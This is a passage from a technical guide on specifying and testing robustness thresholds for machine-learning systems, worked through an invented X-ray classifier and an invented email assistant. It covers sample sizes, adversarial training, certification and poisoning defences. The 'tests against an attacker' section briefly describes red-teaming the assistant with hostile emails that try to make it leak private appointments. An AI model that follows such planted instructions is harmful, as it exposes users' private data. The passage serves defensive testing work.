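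| Confidence level | 95% | 95% |
| Test data | Images of confirmed collapsed lungs from all three scanners | One image per patient, with or without a collapsed lung |
| Responsible person | A senior radiologist approves the limit, and a test lead runs the test | The same |

If the planned baseline sensitivity of 92% holds, sensitivity under noise must be at least 89%. The limit on false alarms should also be set as a number. Most of the 10,000 daily images will show no collapsed lung, so if noise affected every image, each percentage point rise in the false alarm rate would send radiologists nearly 100 more images a day.

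The last row of the table needs two people because the jobs are different. Owotogbe and colleagues want domain experts involved while the team is still deciding which results will be acceptable. They also want the organisation to name who investigates a failure, who chooses the remedy and who may approve continued use. A developer who sets the limits alone will be tempted to choose limits the model can already meet.

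### Stability, sensitivity, relevance and reachability

ISO/IEC describe four properties that a robustness requirement can refer to. In the formulas below, *f*(*x*) is the model's output for an input *x*.

**Stability** is the extent to which the output stays the same when the input changes. For one X-ray *x* and a rotation *R* by an angle *θ*, the classifier is stable if *f*(*R*(*x*, *θ*)) = *f*(*x*) for every *θ* from −5° to 5°. A team can check whether this holds up to a fixed angle, or look for the largest angle at which it holds. ISO/IEC require a stability criterion to hold across a whole domain. Tests on sample images cannot prove this and can only support a claim about how rarely stability fails. A mathematical proof can establish stability for one image under all small rotations, but it does not cover another patient's image.

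**Sensitivity**, in the ISO/IEC sense, is the extent to which the output varies when the input changes. A team can avoid confusing it with the unrelated medical sensitivity of 92% by calling it "output sensitivity" in its documents. If the classifier gives each image a score *s*(*x*) between 0 and 1, a requirement might be |*s*(*x*′) − *s*(*x*)| ≤ 0.1 for every permitted change from *x* to *x*′. This requirement can reveal problems that a stability requirement misses. For example, if the classifier flags every image that scores above 0.5, an image whose score falls from 0.95 to 0.55 is still flagged, but a little more noise could remove the flag.

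**Relevance** ranks the parts of an input by their influence on the output. One common measure for pixel *i* is |∂*s*/∂*xᵢ*|, the rate at which the output score *s* changes with that pixel. In an X-ray of a collapsed lung, the influential pixels should lie near the edge of the lung, and a radiologist would worry if they lay on a text marker in the corner. ISO/IEC's draft on statistical methods warns that people have to interpret these results one image at a time, and that generalising from them amplifies the interpreters' bias. Relevance is therefore a poor basis for a numerical threshold, though it can help to explain a failure.

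**Reachability** concerns whether a system that acts repeatedly can end up in a particular set of states. If *zₜ* is the state at step *t* and *E* is the environment's response, then *zₜ₊₁* = *E*(*zₜ*, *f*(*zₜ*)), and a forbidden set *B* is reachable if some *zₜ* lies in *B*. For the invented email assistant, *B* could contain every state in which a stranger has received a private appointment. ISO/IEC recommend statistical tests of reachability only where the space of outputs is small enough to cover with a sufficient number of sequences. The space of possible emails is too large for this, so tests can find bad sequences for the assistant, but finding none gives little assurance that none exist.

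### Threshold methods in the ISO/IEC draft

Draft ISO/IEC 24029-3, dated December 2025, sets out how to turn such properties into pass or fail decisions. ISO/IEC closed voting on the draft on 28 April 2026 but still list it as under development, so clause numbers and wording may change.

| Method | What the team measures | The system passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Performance drop | Performance in ordinary conditions minus performance in the difficult ones | The drop is below the threshold |
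| Failure rate on targeted tests | Failed tests as a share of all tests run | The share is below the threshold |
| Probability of violation | The estimated chance that a perturbation breaks the required property | The chance is below a critical probability |

The performance-drop method compares sensitivity, or another performance measure, before and after the change, so it requires the correct answers. It suits the 3-point limit, but a relative limit like this can favour the weaker of two models. A model that falls from 92% to 89.5% passes, while one that falls from 97% to 93% fails, although the second model finds more collapsed lungs both before and after the change. A team choosing between models should therefore look at the absolute figures too.

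Targeted tests suit perturbations that engineers understand well enough to create on purpose. In ISO/IEC's examples from text analysis, engineers swap neighbouring letters to imitate typing errors, or add a random web address to a social media post, and check that the output does not change. Such tests do not need correct labels because they compare the model's outputs with each other. The rotation test is one of these and is easy to run, but a classifier that misses the same collapsed lung at every angle will still pass it.

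The third method treats failure as a rare event and estimates its probability. Plain random sampling soon becomes impractical, because a team would need about three million trials with no failure to claim, at 95% confidence, that fewer than one in a million fail. Multi-level splitting reduces the work by dividing the search into steps. The program finds perturbations that push the score some way towards a wrong answer, searches from those for ones that push it further, and multiplies the probabilities of the steps. For example, six steps, each with a probability of one in ten, give a failure probability of one in a million. The estimate depends on which perturbations the team treats as likely, so the method suits scanner noise much better than a deliberate attack.

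ISO/IEC also describe measures that should not have absolute thresholds. Some estimate the smallest change that would alter a decision, and others estimate the curvature of the model's output space. Teams should use these measures only to compare models.

For the three methods in the table, ISO/IEC require the team to set the threshold before the assessment, based on the task, the domain, the use and existing good practice. The team sets and justifies its thresholds at inception. If it sets none then, it must do so during design and development, taking into account an evaluation of baseline performance. It must also set new thresholds for any risk it discovers at that stage. Setting a threshold this late is still acceptable because the baseline shows only how the system performs in ordinary conditions, so the team does not yet know how much noise or rotation will reduce performance.

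Suppose instead that the classifier loses 4.1 points under noise, and the team then decides that a loss of 5 points is tolerable. The team may be right, but a reader of the final report would see only a passed test unless the team recorded the old limit, the result, the reason for the change and who approved it.

The draft's rule compares the *measured* failure rate with the threshold but does not require a confidence level, so a team has to set one itself. A classifier whose true flip rate is 2% has a 36% chance of showing no flips in a test of 50 images (0.98⁵⁰). Its measured rate would then be 0%, and it would pass a 1% limit.

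### Where the 299 images come from

The rotation requirement is that fewer than 1% of outputs flip, at 95% confidence. The simplest version of the test allows no flips, and the team has to work out how many images the test needs.

Suppose the true flip rate is exactly 1%. Each image then has a 99% chance of not flipping, and if the images are independent, the chance of no flip in *n* images is 0.99ⁿ. A higher flip rate makes that chance smaller still. For 95% confidence, a classifier this bad may pass at most 5% of the time:

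0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 2.9957 / 0.01005 = 298.1

So the team needs 299 images. If it wants to tolerate up to two flips, it adds the chances of zero, one and two flips in *n* images at a flip rate of 1%. It then finds the smallest *n* that brings the sum to 5% or less, which is 628.

The 95% describes the test procedure. A classifier that passes does not necessarily have a 95% chance of meeting the requirement, because that chance also depends on what people had reason to believe before the test. Estimating it is left to later assurance.

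This calculation assumes that the images are independent. Ten X-rays of one patient do not meet that assumption, and neither do 299 rotations of a single X-ray. The team also has to specify how it chooses angles. If testers rotate each image once by a random angle, the result describes how the classifier handles a typical rotation. If they try every whole degree from −5 to 5 and count an image as flipped when any angle changes the answer, the result is closer to the stability property, and the test is harder to pass.

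### Budgeting for false rejection

A test strict enough to reject nearly all bad systems can also reject good ones. A classifier with a true flip rate of 0.5% comfortably meets the requirement, but its chance of having no flips on 299 images is 0.995²⁹⁹, or about 22%. The team would reject this satisfactory classifier nearly four times in five.

| True flip rate | Chance of passing with 299 images and no flips | Chance of passing with 628 images and at most two flips |
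|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 39% |
| 0.2% | 55% | 87% |
| 0.1% | 74% | 97% |

Both tests are equally unlikely to pass a classifier at the 1% limit, but the larger one is much less likely to fail a good classifier. To give a classifier with a true flip rate of 0.5% at least an 80% chance of passing, the team would need roughly 1,940 images and could allow up to 12 flips. This is practical for the rotation test, since it needs no labels and the hospital produces 10,000 images a day. It might not be practical for a test in which radiologists must examine every image.

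The problem grows with the number of tests. If each test used its own images, a classifier with a flip rate of only 0.1% under each of five perturbations would pass all five 299-image tests about 22% of the time. With 628 images per test, it would pass all five 88% of the time.

The plan therefore needs to state in advance what happens after a failure. Otherwise, people will be inclined to blame bad luck and rerun the test, and a classifier with a flip rate of 1% has a 14% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. It is better to find the cause, fix it, and repeat the test on new images. Another option is to plan a larger second test from the start, with limits that keep the overall chance of a false pass at 5%. Either way, the schedule and the supply of images must allow for a second test.

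### Testing the three-point limit

The sensitivity test takes more work, because it can use only images that show a collapsed lung. Suppose that 2% of the hospital's images do, and that noise lowers the true sensitivity from 92% to 91%. The team then needs about 1,430 images of collapsed lungs to have an 80% chance of showing, at 95% confidence, that sensitivity is still above 89%. It would have to search a little over a week's output to find them.

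The team can estimate the drop more precisely by testing the same images with and without noise. For example, the classifier might flag 920 of 1,000 images of collapsed lungs. With noise added, it misses 30 of those 920 but flags 12 that it had missed before, for a total of 902. The measured drop is 1.8 points, with an upper 95% limit of about 2.9, so the classifier just passes. If the team had measured the same two rates on separate sets of 1,000 patients, chance differences between the patients would have raised the upper limit to about 3.9 points, and the classifier would have failed.

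ISO/IEC call two such images a minimal pair because they differ only in the perturbation. Teams can make minimal pairs for noise, rotation or missing metadata, but not for a patient's position, because few patients have X-rays taken both standing and in bed on the same day. The team has to compare two different sets of patients instead, and those in bed are usually sicker. Some of the measured drop will therefore come from differences between the patients rather than from their position. The team should state in the plan how it will deal with this, for example by matching patients on the size of the collapse.

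### Combinations of perturbations

Testing each perturbation separately helps to explain a failure, but adding up the separate effects does not reliably predict the combined effect. Noise and underexposure might each lower sensitivity by one percentage point but together lower it by six, because each removes some of the information the classifier needs to find the edge of the lung.

The 72 combinations counted earlier for the classifier are too many to test fully. Pairwise testing, a method from software testing, needs only nine of them to include every pair of settings at least once.

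| Scanner | Exposure | Position | Noise | Metadata |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Dark | Upright | Usual | Complete |
| A | Normal | In bed | High | Incomplete |
| A | Light | In bed | High | Complete |
| B | Dark | In bed | High | Complete |
| B | Normal | Upright | High | Incomplete |
| B | Light | In bed | Usual | Incomplete |
| C | Dark | In bed | High | Incomplete |
| C | Normal | In bed | Usual | Complete |
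| C | Light | Upright | High | Complete |

With a few dozen images per row, such a set is good for finding combinations on which the system performs very badly, but it is far too small to show that each row meets the 3-point limit. When a combination, such as a dark image of someone in bed, has its own entry on the list of perturbations, the same limit applies to it, so the team should reserve enough images to check that it is met.

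### Subgroups that an average can hide

Owotogbe and colleagues warn that overall results can hide weaker performance for particular demographic groups, places or devices. Suppose scanners A, B and C account for 50%, 40% and 10% of collapsed lung cases, and sensitivity under noise is 92%, 91% and 70%. The overall sensitivity is 89.4%, which is above the limit, but the system misses 30% of the cases from scanner C.

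Flip rates can mislead in the same way. If 2% of images show a collapsed lung and 0.9% of all images flip, the classifier meets the 1% requirement. But those flips could all be in images of collapsed lungs that lose their flag, which would affect 45% of the patients who need a flag. The team should run a separate rotation test on at least 299 images of collapsed lungs, because a random sample of 299 images would contain only about six.

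Choosing subgroups requires medical knowledge. Many X-rays of a collapsed lung were taken after treatment, when the patient already had a chest drain, and a model can learn to recognise the drain. Its sensitivity may then look good overall but be poor for untreated patients, for whom the flag matters most.

Small subgroups make it hard to detect drops in performance. With 100 images and a sensitivity near 92%, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points either way, too wide to detect a 3-point drop. A team can include a larger share of images from the rare scanner than it produces in practice, then weight the results to get the overall figure. If that is impossible, the team can set a wider limit for the subgroup and explain why. ISO/IEC also require teams to justify how they divide the data, which makes it harder to choose divisions afterwards that make the system look better.

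### Keeping test data separate

ISO/IEC recommend that test data be "semantically independent" of training data as far as is reasonably practical. Removing duplicate files is not enough, because two X-rays of the same patient taken a day apart are different files that show the same anatomy and often the same collapsed lung. The team should divide the data by patient before anyone trains a model. If it wants to claim that the classifier works in other hospitals, it should also keep at least one hospital's images entirely for testing.

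Developers can leak information in less obvious ways. If they use the test images to choose the score above which the classifier raises a flag, the measured sensitivity will tend to be too high, so they should choose that score on a third set of images. The same problem builds up gradually if they keep adjusting the model and retesting it on the same images. And if they use the same program to add noise to both the training and test X-rays, the model may have learned to handle only that program's noise. The test set should therefore include some images that were already noisy when they came from the scanner.

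The practical remedy is to give the test images to someone outside the development team, record each use, and hold back a reserve for retests. The acceptable rate of false rejection determines the size of that reserve. Trials on prototypes should use other images, or the reserve will run out before the finished system is ready to test.

### Tests against an attacker

The same sample sizes provide much weaker evidence for the invented email assistant. If testers send it 299 different hostile emails and it discloses nothing, this supports the claim that fewer than 1% of emails like these succeed, but an attacker can send a different kind. Even if the success rate stays at 1%, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A team may use the rate to compare two versions of the assistant, but it should not accept a serious harm just because the rate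 is low.

Language models also vary between runs. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, argue that testers should check whether a measured property stays stable under controlled variation, rather than expect identical outputs. They suggest giving confidence intervals for safety-related measures and reporting the variance between runs. For the assistant, the plan should state how many times testers send each email and whether one disclosure in ten runs counts as a failure. One disclosure should count, because an attacker can send the email ten times. In the sample-size formula, thirty emails sent ten times each count as 30 emails, not 300.

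### Are the thresholds arbitrary?

The classifier's limits of 3 points and 1% were arbitrary, and a critic would say that real thresholds often are too. Tamponi and colleagues point out that the robustness article of the EU's AI Act sets general objectives without metrics or acceptability thresholds. They fear that horizontal standards, which apply to every sector, will leave so much room for arbitrary choices that compliance becomes superficial. Writing before the ISO/IEC draft of December 2025, they doubted that it could supply enough detail for every context. They were right about thresholds, since the draft lists what a team should consider but gives no numbers.

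One reply is to derive the number from the harm. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, does this for a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a no-entry sign. The safety assessment allows the system to miss a sign in at most 2 of every 10,000 taxi operations. The camera supplies 12 images of each sign, and the system confirms the sign if it detects it in at least six. It therefore fails when it misses the sign in seven or more images. If *p* is the chance of a miss in one image, and the images are independent, the chance of failure is

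Σ C(12, *i*) *pⁱ* (1 − *p*)¹²⁻ⁱ, for *i* from 7 to 12,

where C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* images from 12. This reaches 2 in 10,000 at *p* ≈ 0.124. Pai adds a margin and requires *p* ≤ 0.1, at which the system would fail about once in 20,000 operations. So a model that finds the sign in only 90% of images can meet a requirement of 99.98% for the whole system.

That result depends heavily on errors being independent across images. Glare that hides a sign in one image will probably hide it in the next. In the worst case, where all 12 images succeed or fail together, the system would miss one sign in ten, 500 times the permitted rate. Pai also calculates that estimating the model's error to within 0.012, with at most a 0.1% chance of being further off, would take 26,393 independent samples. Pai calls the method initial and leaves full validation to later work.

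Even a rough version helps with the classifier. If 2% of 10,000 daily images show a collapsed lung, the classifier misses 16 patients a day at 92% sensitivity and 22 at 89%. A radiologist can judge whether six more patients a day in the ordinary queue would be tolerable, and for how long, much more easily than whether a 3-percentage-point drop in sensitivity would be. The hospital still has to decide for itself how often such a failure may occur, whereas Pai could start from the figure that aviation regulators had already set for minor failures.

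Current practice can also inform the threshold. *Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) turns the AI Act's requirements into automatic checks that run before each release. It sets the robustness threshold at the higher of two values: a floor based on the state of the art, and the system's own documented baseline minus a tolerated drop. Suppose comparable classifiers reach 88% under noise and the tolerated drop is 3 points. With a baseline of 92%, the threshold is 89%. If the finished classifier reached only 90% in ordinary conditions, subtracting 3 points would give 87%, so the 88% floor would apply. The floor limits how far a low baseline can lower the threshold.

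Someone still has to choose the tolerated drop, and the floor is only as good as the products used to set it. If every classifier on the market does badly with portable scanners, a new system can match them and still do badly. Paul and Nandy tried their checks on two deployments, where the checks reproduced all the findings of a manual audit. That is good evidence that the checks work, but it does not establish that the numbers in them were right. A strength of the method is that it makes the team declare and justify each number, so that others can object.

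Defenders of general standards reply that these standards were never meant to set numerical thresholds. Bisconti and Galisai argue that a miss rate acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis, so a horizontal standard cannot set one threshold that suits both. In their view, it should define the test methods and the form of the evidence, and sector standards should add the limits. They give the example of a standard for clinical decision support that sets minimum values for sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy patients the system correctly leaves unflagged) over a stated range of disease prevalence. Tamponi and colleagues propose something similar, so the two sides disagree more about whether anyone is on course to reach this goal than about the goal itself.

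The European drafts partly support the critics. ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-2* (2025), the Serbian standards institute's identical version of the European draft on accuracy and robustness, contains high-level requirements that apply across sectors and still have to be adapted to particular domains. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* page now lists accuracy as a separate part of the series, also "not specific to any particular sector". A hospital that needs a limit this year for a system that detects collapsed lungs will therefore not find one in these drafts.

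The team will have to set its own thresholds, based mainly on the estimated harm and with current practice as the minimum. If the team is still unsure, Bisconti and Galisai suggest a staged release with safeguards and monitoring. The team could run the classifier for a few weeks and compare its flags with the radiologists' reports, without showing the flags to anyone else. The plan should fix the length of that period and the result that would end it, since these are also thresholds.

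## Checking the measures inside the model

Once the thresholds are set, the team has to explain how the planned model could meet them. The team can change the data the model learns from, the training method, the architecture, and the components it buys or downloads. Each measure helps against only some conditions, and several make the model less accurate on ordinary inputs. A reviewer should therefore ask which condition on the list each measure is meant to address.

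### Training data that spans the domain of use

A model's behaviour is least predictable on the kinds of input that were rarest in its training data. Good data coverage means having enough training examples from every part of the domain of use. It addresses the most ordinary risk with the invented X-ray classifier, that the classifier works worse on one scanner or one group of patients. Tamponi and colleagues list scanner model, patient size and radiation dose among the variations that a system for CT scans may have to withstand, and note that even basic problems need thousands of training examples.

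The total number of images tells a reviewer little about coverage. Suppose the data plan promises images of 6,000 patients with a collapsed lung, divided like this:

| Scanner | Upright | In bed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2,400 | 600 |
| B | 2,100 | 500 |
| C | 380 | 20 |

Twenty patients are too few to learn from, and they are likely to be among the sickest. Suppose scanner C detects 20 collapsed lungs a day and a quarter of those patients are in bed. The hospital would need eight weeks to collect another 280 such cases, and radiologists would have to label them. A team that notices the gap during design can start collecting cases while it does other work.

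The plan needs the same table for patients without a collapsed lung. If scanner C is in the emergency department, perhaps 40% of its training images show a collapsed lung, compared with 10% for the other scanners. The model could then learn to recognise the scanner and treat it as a sign of disease. It would do well in tests on similar data but raise false alarms once the hospital used scanner C for routine patients.

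Besides the tables, the reviewer can ask the team to train a prototype on images from scanners A and B and test it on images from scanner C. If performance drops sharply, images from one scanner cannot replace images from another. Even a full table will miss attributes that nobody thought to count, such as chest drains, which show that a patient has been treated.

For the invented email assistant, the vendor has already trained the language model, usually on data the team cannot inspect. The team does control the examples it uses to tune the model. These should include long forwarded threads, messages in mixed languages and mail that needs no reply.

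### Data augmentation

Developers can fill some gaps more easily with data augmentation, which means making altered copies of training examples and keeping the original labels so that the model learns to give the same answer for both. For the classifier, they might add grain, change the contrast or turn the image by up to 5 degrees. This method suits the noise and rotation requirements and requires little extra work beyond longer training.

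An altered training example must still match its label. A strong blur can erase the thin line at the edge of a collapsed lung, and cropping can cut off the top of the chest, where the air usually collects in an upright patient. The model then learns to report a collapsed lung where none is visible. In the assistant's tuning data, a developer can safely add typing errors, but changing "Tuesday" to "Thursday" changes the correct reply. The reviewer should ask for the list of alterations and their ranges, and have a radiologist read 50 of the most heavily altered images without seeing the labels. If the radiologist cannot find the collapsed lung in images labelled as showing one, the range is too wide.

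Training on artificial alterations may not prepare a model for real ones. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), a large comparison of pretrained image models, cites earlier findings that robustness to artificial alterations correlates only weakly with robustness to natural changes in the data. The correlation is stronger when the artificial alterations are varied, so it makes sense to use many kinds. The most useful evidence at this stage comes from testing two prototypes on naturally noisy images, one trained with artificial alterations and one without.

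### Adversarial training

Augmentation uses alterations chosen at random. In adversarial training, developers search for the alteration that does the most harm to the current model, train on that, and repeat. For *n* training examples *xᵢ* with correct answers *yᵢ*, they look for the model parameters *θ* that achieve

min over *θ* of (1/*n*) Σᵢ max { *L*(*f*(*xᵢ* + *δ*; *θ*), *yᵢ*) : *δ* in *S* }

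Here *f* is the model, *δ* is a change to the input, and *L* is the loss, which grows as the model's answer gets worse. The perturbation set *S* contains every change the model should withstand. The inner part finds the worst change in *S* for each example, and the outer part adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on those worst cases. For images, *S* often contains all changes that shift each pixel by at most a fixed amount, such as 4 of the 255 steps between black and white.

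Nobody can solve the inner part exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it with a search. A ten-step search makes training take about ten times as much computation. Other methods need less, including one described in *SORA* (2026) that uses a single step. On PathMNIST, a public set of tissue images, this method produced a model that classified 84.9% of unaltered images correctly, but only 35.5% when an attacker could change each pixel's value by up to 8 levels.

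Protection against one set of changes need not carry over to another, because training with this formula penalises only errors on changes inside *S*. Suppose *S* contains changes with a Euclidean length of at most 1. This length is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, measured on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, changing every pixel by 4 of the 255 steps between black and white gives a length of 3.5, which is far outside the set, though a person would hardly notice the change. Turning a single pixel from black to white gives a length of 1, which is inside the set but would break a limit of 4 steps per pixel.

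Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, report that adversarial training generalises poorly to attacks not used in training. Their example is a model trained against changes of limited Euclidean length and then attacked with spatial distortions. A claim of "adversarial robustness" is therefore almost meaningless unless it names the set of attacks it covers.

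Adversarial training sometimes protects against ordinary image faults too. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) trained networks on five sets of medical images and tested them on copies with faults such as noise, blur and poor contrast. Adversarial training raised average accuracy on these copies from 25% to 46% for tissue images and from 28% to 61% for retinal scans. The exception was PneumoniaMNIST, a set of children's chest X-rays and the closest of the five to the invented classifier's task. They did not test augmentation with the same faults, which might have achieved much of the gain with far less computing, so a team mainly worried about noisy X-rays should try augmentation first.

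Defences often look stronger under a fixed set of tests than under attacks adapted to the specific defence. *RobustBench*, a public benchmark for adversarial robustness, acknowledges this about its own standard test and invites outsiders to submit adapted evaluations. A reviewer should treat a score from a standard test as an upper estimate of robustness, and ask whether the testers knew how the defence worked and had time to adapt their attacks to it. ETSI recommends using independent security testers with skills relevant to the system. At the design stage, it is enough to include these testers in the plan and budget.

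### The price in ordinary accuracy

Papers on adversarial training usually report how their model performs with and without an attack, but not how an ordinary model would perform. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) adds that comparison for 186 models from RobustBench. The table gives the scores of the most robust model in each category. The last column shows how much less accurate all the models in the category are, on average, on unaltered images than ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture.

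| Benchmark | Largest permitted change | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small pictures, 10 classes) | 8 steps per pixel | 93.6% | 75.3% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean length 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100 (small pictures, 100 classes) | 8 steps per pixel | 75.1% | 44.8% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet (larger photos, 1,000 classes) | 4 steps per pixel | 78.8% | 62.1% | 8.5 points |

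The newest of these models dates from 2024. Bunzel had to compare about half of them with a related architecture, so the losses on the CIFAR sets are approximate. All the ImageNet comparisons use the same architecture, but the ordinary model was trained with the original recipe rather than the improved one, so the true loss there may be larger. The loss also varies widely. One ImageNet model slightly outperformed its ordinary counterpart, while another was 20.5 points worse.

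Mouton and colleagues offer an explanation of the loss. They took medical images that a network classified correctly, altered each one slightly so that the network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, and relabelled it with that class. To a radiologist, the images would look unchanged and the labels would look wrong. A second network trained only on this set still classified 82% of the original chest X-rays correctly, when guessing would give 50%. It must have used faint patterns that people cannot see but that predict the disease. Adversarial training discourages a network from using such patterns because a tiny change can reverse them, and the network then loses the accuracy they provided, which in this study was between 2 and 12 points.

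Suppose 200 of the invented classifier's 10,000 daily images show a collapsed lung. If adversarial training lowered sensitivity by 2 to 12 points, the classifier would miss 4 to 24 more patients every day. It would also resist an attacker who makes tiny changes to X-rays, but the team already judged that attacker unlikely in its threat model. Adversarial training therefore seems a poor choice unless a prototype shows that it also helps with noise or a difficult scanner.

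The limit of a 3-point drop under noise would not reveal this loss of sensitivity, because the drop is measured from each model's own baseline. The team should therefore keep the planned 92% as a separate requirement.

### Certified robustness

Even a thorough search for harmful changes may miss one. A certificate avoids this problem because it is a mathematical proof that the answer stays the same for every change up to a stated size. The most widely applicable way to obtain one is randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, put on a firm footing. It works with any classifier, as follows:

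1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise to every pixel, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*.
2. Run the classifier on every copy.
3. Return the most common answer.
4. From the counts, calculate a lower bound *p* on the probability that the classifier gives this answer to a noisy copy.

An attacker's small change shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies slightly, and most of the new cloud overlaps the old one. Cohen and colleagues prove that a change of Euclidean length *d* cannot reduce the probability of the top answer below Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *d*/*σ*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The answer is safe as long as this stays above one half, which holds for every *d* smaller than

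*R* = *σ* Φ⁻¹(*p*)

With *σ* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, so the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

That is a small change. It allows one pixel to shift in value by 163 steps, or 1,000 pixels by 5 steps each. Spread evenly over a 224-by-224-pixel image, it is less than one step per pixel.

The certificate therefore guarantees nothing about a rotated X-ray or one from a new scanner. If a turn of a few degrees changes 5,000 pixels by 25 steps each, the Euclidean length of the change is about 6.9, more than ten times the radius. A scanner that makes every pixel 5 steps brighter produces a change of length 4.4, and a real one would also differ in sharpness and grain. The answer may stay the same in these cases, but the certificate does not guarantee it. A certificate also does not show that the answer is right. If the classifier misses a collapsed lung in nine of ten noisy copies,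 the certificate guarantees the same wrong answer for every image within the radius.

Smoothing also has to run every time the classifier does. If 92% of noisy copies receive the same answer, the program needs about 2,000 copies to establish with 99.9% confidence that the true probability of that answer is at least 0.9. For 10,000 images a day, that is 20 million classifier runs a day, or about 230 a second. At that confidence level, about ten certificates a day could still be based on a bound that is too high.

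More noise gives a larger radius but destroys detail. In the 2019 experiments on ImageNet, accuracy on unaltered images fell from 67% to 44% as *σ* rose from 0.25 to 1. Those scores have since been surpassed, but the trade-off remains. A denoiser, which removes the noise before classification, lets a team smooth a pretrained classifier with much less loss of accuracy. According to *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), one popular type of denoiser estimates the noise inaccurately, so its output differs from the images the classifier learned from. The remedy is to train the classifier on such errors, which requires the right and the means to retrain it.

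Another kind of certificate involves no chance and needs only one run of the model per image. It uses a Lipschitz constant *K*, a limit on how fast the model's score can change as the input changes. If a two-class model flags an image when the score *s* is positive, no change to the image smaller than |*s*|/*K* can reverse the answer. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives a valid *K*, but often one too large to be useful. Twenty layers with a constant of 1.5 each give 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300, which makes |*s*|/*K* close to zero. Designers therefore build every layer to have a constant of 1. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) extended this approach to models with one to two billion parameters, whereas earlier designs mostly had fewer than 32 million. A team has to choose such an architecture from the start, because it cannot add the property to a finished model.

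A reviewer who reads "certified" in a design document should ask for the measure of distance, the radius, the share of test images that are both correctly classified and certified at that radius, and the hardware calculation. For the invented classifier, a certificate probably addresses a minor risk and has major drawbacks.

### Architecture and the pretrained model

Some architectural choices limit robustness however good the training is. Chest X-rays are up to about 43 cm wide, so if the classifier shrinks them to 224 pixels wide, each pixel can cover nearly 2 mm. The line at the edge of a collapsed lung can be thinner than that, and a little noise will hide it. An input 1,024 pixels wide would keep more detail but have 21 times as many pixels to process. The reviewer can check the planned size without a model by asking a radiologist to read 50 X-rays at that size, which takes an afternoon.

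Most teams build an image model by taking a pretrained one, which has already learned from a large general collection of images, and adapting it to their task. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* tested 40 pretrained models on six small datasets, with two forms of adversarial training and three ways of adapting the model. It measured accuracy on clean images, under three kinds of attack, and under ordinary disturbances such as blur. Larger models generally did better, and the best overall was a large convolutional network pretrained on labelled images, although much recent work favours attention-based architectures, the family that includes language models.

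In the study, training only a model's last layer took little compute and predicted fairly well which models would do best after full training. But the best score after full training was 53% higher than the best from last-layer training, so the shorter method is useful for ranking candidates but not for estimating final performance. The ranking also depends on how long and how fully a team can train the model. Models that had already undergone adversarial training came first when the team could adapt them only briefly or partly, but the best of them came ninth after long, full training.

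None of the six datasets was medical, so a hospital should repeat the ranking on its own images and list of perturbations. Tamponi and colleagues add that simpler models are often effective when data are scarce, so the shortlist should include at least one. Even with a good architecture, equally accurate models can differ in robustness after training, so the team has to examine robustness on prototypes.

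### Protection against poisoned data and components

The measures so far assume that nobody has tampered with the training data or the pretrained model. Protecting against poisoning mostly means controlling who can change them and keeping enough records to undo the damage. For both data poisoning and model poisoning, the CEN-CENELEC draft divides the measures into five groups (prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control), and a plan that only mentions screening the data covers just one of them.

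Inspecting training data is a weak safeguard on its own. If an attacker has altered 100 of 100,000 training images, a reviewer who checks a random sample of 300 has only a 26% chance of drawing an altered one, and might not notice the change. ETSI accepts that people will probably discover poisoned data after training, if at all. It therefore requires developers to document where public training data came from and how they obtained and used it. It recommends recording at least the web address and the date and time. If someone later reports that a public X-ray collection was tampered with in March, the team can use these records to tell whether it has the affected copy.

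ETSI requires developers to publish cryptographic hashes for components. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. A matching hash shows that the team has the file the supplier released, but it does not detect tampering before the release.

Tuning the assistant on users' feedback makes it more exposed to attack, because an attacker can submit feedback too. The team can limit how much any one account contributes, have a person review the examples, and keep an earlier version of the assistant to restore. ETSI requires developers to check and clean the data again whenever they revise a model in response to feedback.

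These measures take storage and staff time but do not affect accuracy. To test the plan, a reviewer can pick one training image and ask the team to trace it to its source, then ask how long it would take to remove that source and retrain. If nobody can answer, the team probably cannot recover from poisoning.

### Bought-in and general-purpose models

A team that buys a model takes on someone else's design decisions and has to judge most of them from the supplier's claims. ETSI requires a risk assessment of every external component. Operators that choose a poorly documented or poorly secured component must justify the choice in writing, add mitigating controls and share the documentation with users.

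| Supplier's claim | How far the team can rely on it | What to ask for now |
|---|---|---|
| "This is version 4.1" | Fully for a downloaded file with a matching hash; otherwise only as far as the contract goes | The hash, or a fixed version number |
| "We do not train on your data" | Only as a promise, since the team cannot test it | A contract term and the right to an audit |
| High benchmark scores | Enough to draw up a shortlist | The settings and prompts behind the scores |
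| "Robust to poor image quality" | Very little until the supplier names the conditions | Results for each scanner and each perturbation |
| "Resists hidden instructions" | Very little, even with a high score | Who tested it, and whether they adapted to the defence |
| "Certified" | Only for the stated kind and size of change | The radius, and whether the product itself runs the certified version |

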